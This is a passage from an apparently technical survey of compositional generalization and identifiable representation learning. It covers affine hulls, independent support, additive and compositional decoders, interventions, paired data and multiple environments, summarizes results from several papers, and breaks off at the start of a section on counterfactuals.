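A waterbird on land can be expressed as a landbird on land, minus a landbird on water, plus a waterbird on water. The *discrete affine hull* of a training set contains every combination that can be expressed as a weighted sum of training combinations in this way, with weights that add up to 1. For two factors, these are exactly the combinations whose two values are connected by a path in the graph that links values seen together in training, because the alternating signs along the path give the weights.

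With *m* factors of *d* values each, the hull can contain every combination only if the data include at least *m*(*d* − 1) + 1 of them. For ten two-valued properties, the minimum is 11. The anchor object and ten variants that Uselis and colleagues analysed meet this minimum, since their hull contains all 1,024 objects.

A picture of a waterbird on land is clearly not a sum of three other pictures. Mahajan and colleagues instead assume that additivity holds for an "energy", a number that is high when a picture fits a description badly. In their model, the probability density of picture *x* given the factor values *z* is

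*p*(*x*|*z*) = exp(−Σ *E*ᵢ(*x*, *z*ᵢ)) / *Z*(*z*),

where each factor contributes one energy term and *Z* scales the total probability to 1. The terms can be almost any functions of the picture, so this leaves much more freedom than adding pixels would. The main restriction is that no term can depend on the bird and the background jointly.

A model of this form that is correct for every training combination is provably also correct for every combination in the hull. For each training combination, the learned total energy can differ from the true one only by a constant that is the same for all pictures. The energy of a new combination in the hull is a sum and difference of training energies, so its error is also the same for all pictures, and rescaling the total probability to 1 removes that error. The guarantee provably cannot extend beyond the hull.

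The hull grows quickly as training combinations are added. For *m* factors with *d* values each, 2*c*(*md* + *d* log *d*) random draws give a hull that covers every combination with probability above 1 − 1/*c*, provided *d* is large enough. With five factors of 100 values each, about 19,000 draws are enough for a 90% chance of covering all ten billion combinations.

An ordinary classifier still fails on the missing combinations, because it learns to give them zero probability. Mahajan and colleagues' method first trains a classifier with additive energies to predict all the factors at once. It then recalculates the offset for every combination, including the unseen ones. To test it, they measured accuracy on whichever group came out worst when some groups were missing from training. NICO++ already lacked some groups in its training data. From each of the other data sets they removed one group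 at a time, and the figures for those are averages over the choice of missing group:

| Data set | Ordinary training | New method without recalculated offsets | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 43.0% | 55.7% | 78.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 39.0% | 58.9% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 7.5% | 30.4% | 58.7% |
| NICO++ (images, 360 groups) | 35.3% | 31.0% | 40.3% |

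The gain on NICO++ is only slightly larger than its standard error. Existing methods that also use labels for both factors do much better than ordinary training on some of these data sets, and the best of them reached 75.5% on Waterbirds. All the networks had already been trained on other data, which may well have included ducks on grass. The experiments therefore support the recalculation step more firmly than they support the claim that a network can handle a combination absent from all its training data.

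### Independent support as a sign of the right factors

All of these results assume that the learner already knows the factors. Independent support is a much stronger requirement than connectedness, since every combination must be possible, but researchers have proposed it for the harder task of discovering the factors without labels.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024) defines disentanglement causally. A representation is disentangled if its parts correspond to features that generate the object and do not cause one another, although a hidden common cause may make them correlated. Wang and Jordan prove that such features must have independent support if positivity holds, meaning that every value of each feature remains possible whatever the state of the common cause. Without positivity, a hidden cause could rule out some combinations of values even though neither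 feature affects the other.

Positivity is a demanding assumption. Suppose that one machine makes red circles and another makes blue squares. Colour does not cause shape, but the choice of machine excludes blue circles, so positivity fails and the theorem does not apply. In Wang and Jordan's example of skin colour and skin texture, a common cause that includes detailed genetic information probably limits which skin colours are possible, whereas a coarser cause might only make some more likely. Wang and Jordan's method for finding the features that determine a label discards both features when two are perfectly correlated in the training data.

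When positivity holds, the theorem gives a way to reject bad representations without labels. Wang and Jordan rescale each code to run from 0 to 1, then measure the largest distance from any point in the full square, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to the nearest code that occurs. The distance is zero if the codes fill the square. On drawings of simple shapes, they estimated this distance as 0.13 for the true factors, 0.14 for the true factors in a strongly correlated subset, and 0.27 for a nonlinear mixture with low correlations. A test based on correlation would have ranked the mixture above the true factors in the correlated subset. But in the world where every hue has its own size, the true hue and size lie along the diagonal of the square and score about 0.71, so the distance test would reject the right factors.

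A wrong representation can also pass the test. The twisted disc that Ghosh and colleagues constructed fills the same square as the original factors and passes. In response, Wang and Jordan added an assumption to their theorem that restricts how two rival representations may relate to each other. This did not satisfy Ghosh and colleagues, who found it unclear what the assumption implied about the process that generates the data, or whether anyone could test it. In the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and Jordan concede that independent support alone is usually insufficient. They now argue that it can be enough if something else has already reduced the possible mixtures to linear ones.

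### A case in which independent support is enough

In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem of this kind. They assume that each factor has a limited range, that every pair of factors has independent support, and that the decoder is a polynomial. Each pixel is then a sum of terms such as hue, size, hue × size and size². The learner must also use a polynomial decoder of the same degree, reproduce every image exactly, and find codes that have independent support. Under these and some technical conditions, the codes match the true factors except for their order, scale and offset.

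The polynomial decoder rules out nonlinear mixtures. Suppose there is a single factor *z* with a learned code *ẑ*, and the true and learned decoders both have degree two. Because the decoders produce the same images, and the images contain enough separate measurements, we can solve for *ẑ* and *ẑ*² as polynomials in *z* of degree at most two. If *ẑ* contained a *z*² term, *ẑ*² would contain a *z*⁴ term, which exceeds that degree, so *ẑ* must be a multiple of *z* plus a constant. With several factors, a similar argument shows that each code is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant. This excludes both the twisted disc and the codes made by converting factors to Gaussians and rotating them.

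Independent support then rules out the weighted sums. Suppose that hue and size are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and that the learner's codes are hue + size and hue − size. The first code is −2 only when hue and size are both −1, and the second is 2 only when hue is 1 and size is −1. Each of these values occurs in some image, but no image can have both, since its hue would have to be −1 and 1 at once. The codes therefore lack independent support, and the learner must reject them. The same conflict arises whenever two codes share a factor. Since there are as many codes as factors and no code is redundant, each code must depend on exactly one factor.

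This argument depends on which combinations occur, not how often, so the factors can be correlated. Linear independent component analysis needs fully independent factors, and Ahuja and colleagues' theorem extends it to many dependent ones. The factors must have limited ranges, because a factor without a maximum or minimum creates no corners. The theorem also requires the possible combinations to fill some region of the space, which excludes a world where size is an exact function of hue. With finite data, strong correlation still makes the factors harder to separate, because the corners that expose a mixed code include combinations such as the highest hue with the smallest size, which are the rarest when hue and size rise together.

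Ahuja and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data, with 200 measurements per example generated by polynomials of degree two or three. They scored the codes by their average correlation with the true factors. When the factors were independent and evenly spread, the scores were about 99% for six factors and between 91% and 95% for ten. When the factors influenced one another in ways that violated independent support, the same procedure scored 59% to 73%. The procedure searches for codes that fill a box, but the true factors did not fill one in this case.

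## Conditions on how the factors combine

Ahuja and colleagues assumed that every pair of factors had independent support, and their procedure did much worse when this assumption failed. If some combinations never occur, a learner needs something else, such as an assumption about the decoder. The customer in the tile shop could work out the price of tiles that were not in stock because each price was the sum of a charge for colour and a charge for shape. A similar assumption about images can also help a learner discover the factors themselves.

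### Images that are sums of parts

Suppose every picture shows two balls on a black background, and each ball moves only up and down. The factors are the heights of the balls, *z*₁ and *z*₂. If the balls never overlap, each picture is the sum of two simpler pictures, one of each ball alone:

*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂)

In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) studied decoders of this form. They proved that, under some technical conditions, a learner separates the balls without labels if its own decoder is additive and reproduces every training picture exactly. The theorem allows the balls' heights to depend on each other. If the balls also move sideways, it guarantees that the learner separates one ball from the other, but not that it separates a ball's height from its sideways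 position.

The proof looks at what happens when both of the learner's codes, *a* and *b*, change. Because the learner's decoder is additive, changing *a* alters the picture in the same way whatever *b* is, so the second derivative of the picture with respect to *a* and *b* is zero. The true heights are functions of the codes, so we can work out the same derivative from the true decoder:

*f*₁″·(∂*z*₁/∂*a*)(∂*z*₁/∂*b*) + *f*₁′·∂²*z*₁/∂*a*∂*b* + *f*₂″·(∂*z*₂/∂*a*)(∂*z*₂/∂*b*) + *f*₂′·∂²*z*₂/∂*a*∂*b* = 0

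Here *f*₁′, *f*₁″, *f*₂′ and *f*₂″ are lists with one number per pixel. If no list is a weighted sum of the other three, the equation can hold only if every coefficient is zero. In particular, (∂*z*₁/∂*a*)(∂*z*₁/∂*b*) must be zero, so the first ball's height can depend on at most one of *a* and *b*. The same is true of the second ball.

Lachapelle and colleagues call this condition on the lists "sufficient nonlinearity". A linear decoder violates it because all its second derivatives are zero, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier result that a rotation of independent Gaussian factors can't be detected.

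The argument works only where the learner can vary the codes in every direction. The theorem therefore requires a "regularly closed" support, meaning a filled region with its boundary and no stray points or curves. The region must also be in one piece, because otherwise code *a* could follow the first ball in one piece and the second ball in another. Within these limits, the region can have almost any shape.

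### From separate parts to new combinations

In one of their experiments, Lachapelle and colleagues let both heights run from 0 to 1 but left out every picture with both balls in the upper half. The support was an L-shaped region. An additive decoder that has separated the balls can fill in the missing quarter, because it has already drawn each ball high up while the other was low. In every pixel,

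picture(high, high) = picture(high, low) + picture(low, high) − picture(low, low),

which is the customer's calculation for a missing tile. The guarantee covers every combination of values that occurred separately in training.

Separating the factors does not by itself ensure that a decoder draws new combinations correctly. A decoder could have one code for each ball and draw every training picture correctly, yet turn the whole picture green whenever both codes exceed 0.5, a combination absent from training. An additive decoder cannot do that, because the green would have to depend on both codes at once.

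The researchers compared an additive decoder with an unrestricted one, using ten random starts for each. Both reproduced the training pictures with small errors. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match between codes and true heights, the additive decoder scored 91.5 on the L-shaped data and the unrestricted one 70.6. On pictures from the missing quarter, they scored 89.5 and 73.7. When the balls could also move sideways, the additive decoder scored 92.2 and the unrestricted one 53.9 with independent positions, and 99.9 and 78.1 with dependent ones. In the sideways experiments, the researchers discarded all pictures in which one ball hid part of the other, since an additive decoder cannot represent them. The results therefore support the theorem on pictures made to satisfy its assumptions, but provide little evidence about photographs.

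### When one part hides another

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow parts to combine in other ways. Their images contain two sprites, which are small shapes with a position, size and colour. A compositional function draws each part separately and then combines the results:

*f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = *C*(*φ*₁(*z*₁), *φ*₂(*z*₂))

In the sprite images, *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ draw the sprites, and *C* lays the first over the second. Any function fits the definition if *C* can compute the whole function, so the theorem's substantive assumption is that the learner knows *C*. The learner also receives the true factor values with every training image, so the result is about generalizing to new combinations of factors, not discovering the factors.

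The training images must meet two conditions. *Compositional support* means that every state a sprite can have in the test images also occurs somewhere in training. *Sufficient support* means that the training images reveal each of those states completely. If a red circle always covers the left half of a certain blue square, the images don't determine how that half should look. Some other image must show the same square with that half uncovered. Formally, the derivatives of *C* with respect to the square's picture, summed over a set of images containing that square, must have full rank.

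The team trained networks on 100,000 images and measured how well the networks drew sprites from the full range of combinations. In the table, 1 is a perfect score, and 0 means no better than always drawing the average image.

| Training images | Network | Score on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | Ordinary | 0.931 |
| All combinations | Compositional | 0.957 |
| One sprite varies while the other keeps a base state | Ordinary | −0.500 |
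| One sprite varies while the other keeps a base state | Compositional | 0.951 |
| Sprites always fairly similar | Compositional | 0.945 |
| Sprites always very similar | Compositional | 0.589 |
| Some sprite states missing | Compositional | 0.895 |

In the third row, the ordinary network scored 0.948 on combinations like those it had trained on, so its performance there did not reveal its failure on other combinations. When the sprites were always very similar, they overlapped so much that parts of the one behind were never visible. When some states were missing, the errors occurred at exactly those states.

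The conditions are stricter than necessary, at least for these networks. One version combined the sprites using transparency, and no training set can satisfy sufficient support for that way of combining them. This version still drew new combinations well, with lower error than the original.

In an autoencoder, an encoder turns images into codes and a decoder draws images from codes. Training forces the encoder to undo the decoder only on training images, so the encoder can fail on a new combination that the decoder draws perfectly. To prevent this, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, swap codes between two training images, draw the result, and penalise the encoder if it doesn't recover the swapped codes. They prove that the autoencoder then handles new combinations, without labels, if its decoder is additive and, on the training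 images, no pixel responds to more than one object's code. Each pixel of the true images must also depend on at most one object, every state of each object must occur in training, and the support must be convex. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so this condition excludes the L-shaped region that Lachapelle and colleagues used.

### Limits on interaction

Objects in real scenes hide, shade and reflect one another. Brady and colleagues therefore allow factors of different concepts to interact, as long as these interactions are simpler than those between factors of the same concept. For example, a car can move without changing the structure of the street around it, but if only its front half moved, the result would no longer be a car.

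They define the complexity of an interaction by derivatives. With *n* = 0, factors *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* of different concepts must satisfy

(∂*f*/∂*zᵢ*) · (∂*f*/∂*zⱼ*) = 0 in every pixel.

Two lamps that light separate walls meet this condition, because no pixel changes with both dimmer switches. With *n* = 1, the condition is

∂²*f*/∂*zᵢ*∂*zⱼ* = 0.

Suppose both lamps light the same wall, and its brightness is 3*z*₁² + 2*z*₂². The first derivatives are 6*z*₁ and 4*z*₂, whose product is usually not zero, so the lamps break the condition for *n* = 0. The derivative of 6*z*₁ with respect to *z*₂ is zero, so they meet the condition for *n* = 1, and the decoder is additive. If the second switch also moved a shutter in front of the first lamp, the brightness might include a term *z*₁*z*₂. Its second derivative with respect to both factors is 1, which breaks the condition for *n* = 1. The term still meets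 the condition for *n* = 2, which only requires third derivatives involving both factors to be zero.

However a concept is divided in two, the factors in one part must interact with those in the other at order *n* + 1. This lets the learner find the concepts. If it gave the front and back of a car separate codes, its decoder would need an interaction of order *n* + 1 between them. The decoder allows interactions between codes only up to order *n*, so it could not reproduce the images. A further condition, similar to sufficient nonlinearity, prevents the learner from removing the interaction by relabelling the factors.

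Brady and colleagues prove separation for *n* up to 2, assuming the support is a filled region and is connected in two technical senses. Once a model has separated the concepts, their extrapolation theorem needs only the filled region. With *n* = 2, the decoder is a sum of separate parts plus products such as *cz*₁*z*₂. The effect of a small change in *z*₁ is then a linear function of *z*₂, so its values over a short range of *z*₂ determine it everywhere. Extrapolation also requires the interaction limit to hold for the unseen combinations.

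Their experiments tested only separation. They trained a transformer with one penalty for using more codes than necessary and another for interactions between codes. Together, the penalties raised an object-separation score from 80.5% to 93.6% on simple sprites and from 92.7% to 96.5% on rendered scenes. The penalty for extra codes alone reached 92.6% and 96.6%, so the interaction penalty added little on this score.

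*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) extends this approach with several other conditions on how factors affect an image. One of them, the "sparsity gap", lets factors share some pixels. Suppose two factors affect ten pixels each and share three. A table of which factor affects which pixel has 20 entries. If a learner replaces the first factor with a mixture of the two, the mixture affects 17 pixels, or 14 if the two factors' effects on the shared pixels cancel. Adding the second factor's ten pixels gives at least 24 entries, so a learner that looks for the table with the fewest entries will choose the unmixed factors. If the factors shared six pixels, the mixture might affect only eight, for a total of 18 entries, and the learner could choose the mixture instead.

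Matthes and colleagues prove that factors can be separated, but make no claim about new combinations of them. They assume an open support, and explain in a footnote that each factor can then vary on its own at every point. This assumption excludes factors that never vary independently. In their experiments, a practical substitute for the sparsity gap worked when factors shared few measurements, but as the overlap grew, training became more likely to end in a poor solution.

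### Perpendicular effects

Simon and colleagues allow other kinds of interaction, because their theorem requires only that different factors have perpendicular effects on the image. If we describe their ball on a field by its distance and direction from a fixed point, the same change in direction moves a distant ball farther than a near one, so the two factors interact and the decoder is not additive. But changing the direction always moves the ball perpendicular to the way changing the distance moves it.

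Coordinates along the sides of the field also have perpendicular effects, so the theorem needs its other assumption, that every combination of factor values is possible. On a rectangular field, the side coordinates satisfy this assumption, but distance and direction from a corner do not, because the greatest distance occurs only towards the opposite corner. On a field shaped like part of a ring, distance and direction from the ring's centre would satisfy it instead. The shape of the support therefore determines which description the theorem selects.

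Simon and colleagues give altitude and temperature as an example of dependent factors that meet this requirement, since a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. The theorem shows that the factors can be separated, but it doesn't cover combinations outside the support, because it assumes there are none.

The test of the theorem used 720 models and artificial data with three, six or nine factors, constructed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Models without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Adding the penalty greatly improved recovery, and the improvement was about the same whether the factors were independent or dependent.

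Rolínek and colleagues traced a bias in VAEs to the separate noise on each code. In a second experiment relevant to this bias, Simon and colleagues replaced that noise with a more flexible kind and kept the training objective the same. A standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on one set of images and from 0.53 to 0.18 on another. This is good evidence that the separate noise helps these models to separate factors, as well as the pressure towards independent codes.

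### Borrowing parts from other combinations

Someone who has seen chickens eat rice can imagine a peacock eating rice without ever having seen one do it. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, turn this idea into a theorem about images with several levels of factors. A description such as "peacock" sets high-level factors. These influence lower-level factors, such as beaks and tails, which determine the image. A "module" is the rule that produces one factor from the factors that directly influence it.

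The theorem guarantees generalization to a new combination if, for every module, some training combination covers the full range of inputs that the module will receive. Different modules can rely on different training examples. For a peacock eating rice, images of chickens eating rice can cover the inputs to the module for a beak picking up rice, and images of peacocks doing other things can cover the inputs to the module for the tail. This assumption is much looser than additivity because the factors inside a module can interact in any way. But factors that interact directly must have occurred together in training, so the theorem would not apply if no training image showed an animal with a beak eating rice. The guarantee is therefore strongest when each module has few inputs.

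Kong and colleagues also prove that a learner can recover the factors from pairs of texts and images. The result requires that factors on the same level be independent once the level above is fixed, and that each respond differently to changes in that level. A level with ten factors needs at least 21 suitably different settings of the level above. The factors must also have a smooth joint density, so one factor cannot be an exact function of another on its level.

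They used these ideas to modify Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. Its score on 1,065 detailed prompts rose from 63.2 to 79.3. The new version also had a different text encoder and was trained on detailed descriptions of image regions, which may explain part of the gain. Removing the penalty meant to keep interactions sparse lowered some scores and slightly raised others, including the one for relations between objects. The benchmark measures whether images match their prompts, but it does not establish that the combinations in those prompts were absent from training.

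### When the factors never vary independently

The theorems need different kinds of support:

| Result | Support required | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lachapelle and colleagues | A filled region in one piece | Separation and extrapolation |
| Wiedemer and colleagues | Every state of each part, fully revealed, with changes in each part observable | Extrapolation, with the factors given |
| Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues | A convex set with every state of each object | Separation and extrapolation |
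| Brady and colleagues | A filled region, with further connectedness for separation | Separation and extrapolation |
| Matthes and colleagues | An open region, with further connectedness for a consistent result throughout | Separation |
| Simon and colleagues | Every combination of values | Separation |
| Kong and colleagues | Each module's inputs covered by a training combination, and enough variation between levels for separation | Separation and extrapolation |

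None of them gives a general guarantee when one factor is an exact function of another. If the two balls always have the same height, an additive decoder can reproduce every training picture by using its first code to draw both balls and ignoring its second, much as a decoder could ignore the size code when size was a function of hue.

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues remark that the training support could essentially be a one-dimensional curve. Although a straight line is also convex, a guarantee that the two balls are separated on it would need an assumption beyond those of their separation theorem. The assumption would have to exclude a decoder that draws both balls from one code, because that decoder is additive and none of its pixels depends on two codes. If the encoder always sets the second code to zero, the penalty for failing to recover swapped codes is also zero, so swapping codes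 between pictures does not expose the problem.

A one-dimensional support can be enough if it consists of two lines, with a different factor varying along each, like a tile shop that stocks only the first row and first column. If the factors are known and the images are additive, these two lines determine all other combinations. The third and fourth rows of the sprite table come from a similar training set, in which each sprite varied while the other stayed in a base state.

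A stronger assumption, such as that the parts are identical, can sometimes let us separate their contributions even when they always change together. Suppose two lamps of the same make light a wall and always have the same setting, *s*. If each contributes *b*(*s*), the wall's brightness is 2*b*(*s*), so half of it is one lamp's contribution. We can then predict the brightness for any two settings, including unequal ones. This fails if the second lamp always has the opposite setting, 1 − *s*, because the sum *b*(*s*) + *b*(1 − *s*) does not determine *b*. Wiedemer and colleagues note more generally that identical parts would allow much smaller training supports. But the assumption only extends the predictions to new combinations, and we must already know that there are two lamps and that they are alike.

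### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

An assumption about unseen combinations is hard to test with data that lack them. Suppose a spark jumps between the two balls whenever both are in the upper half of the picture. The L-shaped training set contains no such pictures, so an additive decoder fits it perfectly whether or not sparks occur. A learner would have grounds to reject additivity if no additive decoder could fit the training pictures, but a good fit gives no direct evidence about the missing quarter.

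Lachapelle and colleagues accept that some recombined images may be unreasonable, and they state as a separate assumption that the new combinations are reasonable. They also point out that the decoder must be restricted in some way, because an arbitrary decoder can do anything outside the support. This argument doesn't justify their particular restriction.

Wiedemer and colleagues reply that people often know roughly how parts combine, as with objects in a scene or instruments in a recording. This is a good answer when the knowledge comes from outside the training data, such as the knowledge that near objects hide far ones. They concede that it doesn't apply to language, where the learner would also have to discover the rule of combination.

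Brady and colleagues acknowledge that *n* is usually unknown, and they penalise interactions instead of fixing a limit. The learner then prefers the simplest interactions that fit the images, but the unseen combinations may involve more complicated ones. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the network of hidden factors is hard to verify on real data, and they cite their model's performance as support. Good performance shows that their design is useful, but designs without those hidden factors might perform as well.

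Simon and colleagues instead make perpendicular effects part of the definition of separate factors. This makes the assumption true by definition, but it leaves open whether the properties that people name, such as hue and size, are factors in that sense. The answer can depend on the units of measurement. If one property changes two pixels by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1), their effects are perpendicular. Doubling the scale of the first pixel turns these changes into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not perpendicular, although the objects have not changed.

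## What interventions, paired examples and changes of setting add

Besides restricting the decoder, one can make up for missing combinations by producing them. A steel rod lengthens as it warms, so passive records show its temperature and length rising together. Cutting the rod while it is hot separates the two properties, because it produces a short, hot rod, which never appears in the passive records. Heating the rod with a burner doesn't separate them, because the length still follows the temperature.

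An intervention therefore has to act on the right property. When one property causes the other, only setting the effect directly breaks the link. When the two have a common cause, as when one machine makes red circles and another makes blue squares, either repainting or reshaping the objects breaks it. Researchers who don't know how two properties are connected need to set each of them in turn.

Interventions also differ in strength. A *soft* intervention changes how a factor depends on its causes, such as when a manufacturer switches to an alloy that expands less. A *perfect* intervention removes that dependence, such as when someone cuts rods to random lengths. A *do-intervention* sets the factor to the same value in every example, such as when someone cuts every rod to one metre.

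### One intervention for each factor

Producing the missing combinations doesn't settle which two properties there are, because colour and "matching" (red circles and blue squares are matched) still describe the four kinds of coloured shape as well as colour and shape do. Interventions can settle this, because they show which properties can change alone. The table gives the percentage of each kind of object before and after two perfect interventions:

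| Data set | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Colour set by hand, 90% red | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Shape set by hand, 90% circles | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |

In the second row, half of the red objects and half of the blue ones are still matched, so "colour and matching" fits as well as "colour and shape". In the third row, 90% of red objects are matched but only 10% of blue ones. A perfect intervention on one factor could not have created that dependence if matching were a separate factor, so the learner can reject "colour and matching". A third description, "shape and matching", fits the third row but not the second. The learner needs both interventions to rule out the two alternatives, but it does not need to be told which factor each intervention set.

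Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that one perfect intervention per factor, together with passive data, is enough when the factors influence one another linearly and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. In the worst case, it is also necessary. They illustrate the need with two hidden factors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and two measurements:

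*x*₁ = −2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and *x*₂ = 2*z*₁ − *z*₂.

The second factor influences the first through *z*₁ = *e* − *z*₂, where *e* is noise independent of *z*₂ and both have variance 1. Substituting for *z*₁ gives *x*₁ = −2*e* + 4*z*₂ and *x*₂ = 2*e* − 3*z*₂, so another model can treat *e* and *z*₂ as the factors, with neither influencing the other. The two models still give the same distribution of *x*₁ and *x*₂ after an intervention that cuts the variance of *z*₂ to 1/4.

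An intervention on *z*₁ distinguishes the two models. If someone replaces *z*₁ with fresh noise of variance 1, the variance of *x*₁ falls from 20 to 8. In the rival model, a change to *e* alone cannot bring the variance of *x*₁ below 16. A change to *z*₂ alone could bring it to 8, but the variance of *x*₂ would then be 6.25 instead of its actual value of 5.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per factor is also enough when there are more factors than measurements. In that case the noise must be non-Gaussian, and the learner needs more than the variances and covariances.

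von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption of linearity in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. Their proof compares how often the same image occurs in different data sets. If hue influences size, setting the hue by hand changes how common each hue is but not how size depends on hue. The frequency of an image after the intervention, divided by its frequency before, is therefore

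*p*′(hue) / *p*(hue),

because the terms for size cancel. If this ratio always rises or always falls as the hue increases, it reveals the hue up to a change of scale, whatever the decoder does.

The same comparison is less informative for size, because its ratio, *p*′(size) / *p*(size | hue), depends on both factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that, with two factors, passive data and one perfect intervention on each factor are still enough, unless the distributions before and after intervention match in an unlikely way. For more factors, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each. The ratio between the two data sets for size, *p*′(size) / *p*″(size), again involves only one factor. The learner must know which two data sets come from interventions on the same factor, but need not know which factor it is.

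The two-factor result was tested on 50 artificial systems. In most of them, the model with the correct causal direction and intervention targets fitted new data best, and only this model approximately recovered the factors.

Both theorems assume that the factors already vary separately to some extent. Squires and colleagues assume that every factor has some noise of its own, and von Kügelgen and colleagues require every combination of factor values to be possible in every data set. A rod whose length is an exact function of its temperature meets neither condition. Cutting rods to random lengths would still provide the missing combinations, but neither theorem guarantees what a learner would recover from them.

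The requirement that each intervention affect only one factor is also hard to meet. Squires and colleagues suggest studying cells by exposing them to different small molecules, each of which would have to completely disrupt exactly one mechanism. They don't expect every molecule to be that selective and propose filtering out those that aren't.

### Pairs that share some factors

Pairs of examples can take the place of separate interventions. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider pairs of images in which the second image keeps some of the first image's factors and resamples the rest. The learner knows how many factors changed but not which ones. Locatello and colleagues prove that independent factors are then identifiable if, for every factor, there are two pairs whose sets of shared factors overlap only in that factor.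 For example, if one pair shares hue and size and another shares hue and viewing angle, the two sets overlap only in hue.

The coloured shapes show why it matters which factors the pairs share. If every pair shows an object before and after repainting, its shape stays the same while its colour and its matching change. A learner can describe this as a change in either colour or matching, with shape fixed. A pair that shares colour and differs in shape rules out the second description, because shape and matching would both change when only one factor is supposed to.

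Paired examples cannot separate hue from size if the two always change together or stay the same together. The rotated codes that unsupervised learning could not distinguish from hue and size stay the same whenever both factors do, and take new independent values whenever both are redrawn. They therefore reproduce every pair as well as hue and size do.

Locatello and colleagues turned the theorem into a modified VAE that also estimates how many factors changed. It encodes both images, treats the codes that differ least as shared, and averages those codes before reconstructing the images. They trained 6,000 models on pairs from five data sets, including one of robot arm photographs, and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. The models trained on pairs separated the factors better, and reconstruction error was enough to select good ones without labels. Results improved when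 fewer factors changed. An older method often did worse than the new one when it had information about only one of several changed factors, even though the new one had no such information.

They also tested classifiers on values absent from their labelled training data, for example by training on red objects and testing on other colours. Accuracy was lower than on ordinary test data but well above that of a classifier that ignored the images. The encoder had already learned from unlabelled pairs that included these values, so the test shows that pairs can help a later classifier but doesn't show that the whole system can handle values absent from all its training data.

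Locatello and colleagues made their pairs by drawing new values for factors they already knew. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, object that such data are hard to collect because someone must control the hidden factors. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) gives photographs of different people wearing the same glasses as an example of pairs that are easier to obtain than labels. But if the glasses are always identical, the photographs share both frame shape and lens tint, so these pairs alone do not separate the two.

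### Data from several settings

Even without intervention by researchers, data sets from different countries, hospitals or years can share a decoder but have different distributions of the factors. These differences are useful only if they don't affect all the factors in the same way.

Suppose hue and size are independent Gaussian factors in every country. Both have variance 1 in one country and 4 in another, so the cloud of points is round in each and a learner cannot detect a 45-degree rotation. In a third country, hue has variance 1 and size has variance 4. The rotated codes have a correlation of −0.6 there, so a learner that requires independent factors within each country can reject them. Adding more countries would not help if the two variances always changed in proportion.

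Zhang and colleagues allow the factors to influence one another, which makes the requirements stricter. They call two factors linked if the two remain dependent when all the others are fixed. With *n* factors and *m* links, their theorem requires at least 2*n* + *m* + 1 settings, so two linked factors need at least six. The settings must also change the distribution in sufficiently different ways, and the countries with equal variances don't meet this condition.

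Even then, a recovered factor may still be mixed with a factor it is linked to, if that second factor is also linked to all of the first factor's other neighbours. In a chain where hue is linked to size and size to weight, the theorem guarantees that size is recovered without any mixing, because hue and weight have no direct link, but hue and weight may each remain mixed with size. With only two linked factors, each may remain mixed with the other, so the six settings do not guarantee that a learner can separate them.

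Jin and Syrgkanis show that, in a linear model with non-Gaussian noise, as many sufficiently varied settings as there are factors can reveal which factors influence which. But the factors themselves may still be ambiguous. Suppose size is *w* × hue plus noise, with *w* equal to 1 in one country and 2 in another. A learner could use "size + hue" in place of size, because this sum also depends linearly on hue, with weights of 2 and 3, and the decoder can subtract hue before drawing the object.

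Adding countries with different weights does not remove this ambiguity. A perfect intervention on size removes it, because the true weight becomes 0 while the weight for "size + hue" becomes 1. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that soft interventions cannot generally remove such ambiguities, even when each affects only one factor. This is a problem for using changes of setting in practice, because they also argue that researchers who haven't yet identified the hidden factors may not know how to perform perfect interventions on them.

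### Classes with different concepts

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) use labelled classes as the settings. They prove that a learner can separate what is unique to each class from the concepts of the other class. Their example compares sharks, which are sleek ocean predators, with turtles, which have shells and also live in the ocean. The comparison separates both being a predator and having a shell from living in the ocean.

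Comparing sharks with turtles does not separate being a predator from having a sleek body, because sharks have both and turtles have neither. Adding a class with only one of these concepts, such as sleek fish that eat only plants, would make it possible to separate them by this method. Adding classes would not help if every class had both concepts or neither.

Comparing classes can still separate some concepts when the data aren't varied enough to separate all of them. The theorem allows any smooth, invertible decoder from concepts to images, but it requires the learner to prefer the sparsest pattern of links between classes and concepts, and it assumes that concepts are independent within a class. Zheng and colleagues argue that wings and feathers, though related, become independent once we know that an animal is a bird. This is plausible for the presence of wings and feathers but less so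 for their sizes, since larger birds tend to have larger wings and longer feathers.

### What would have happened in this very case

A captain steers north, and an unseen current carries the boat off course. Neither ordinary records nor randomized trials can show on their own where the boat would have ended up if the captain had steered east in the same current.

The simplest example in *Counterfactual World Models* has two actions and a hidden disturbance *u*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The first action always gives the outcome *u*. The second gives *u* in one world and 1 − *u* in another:

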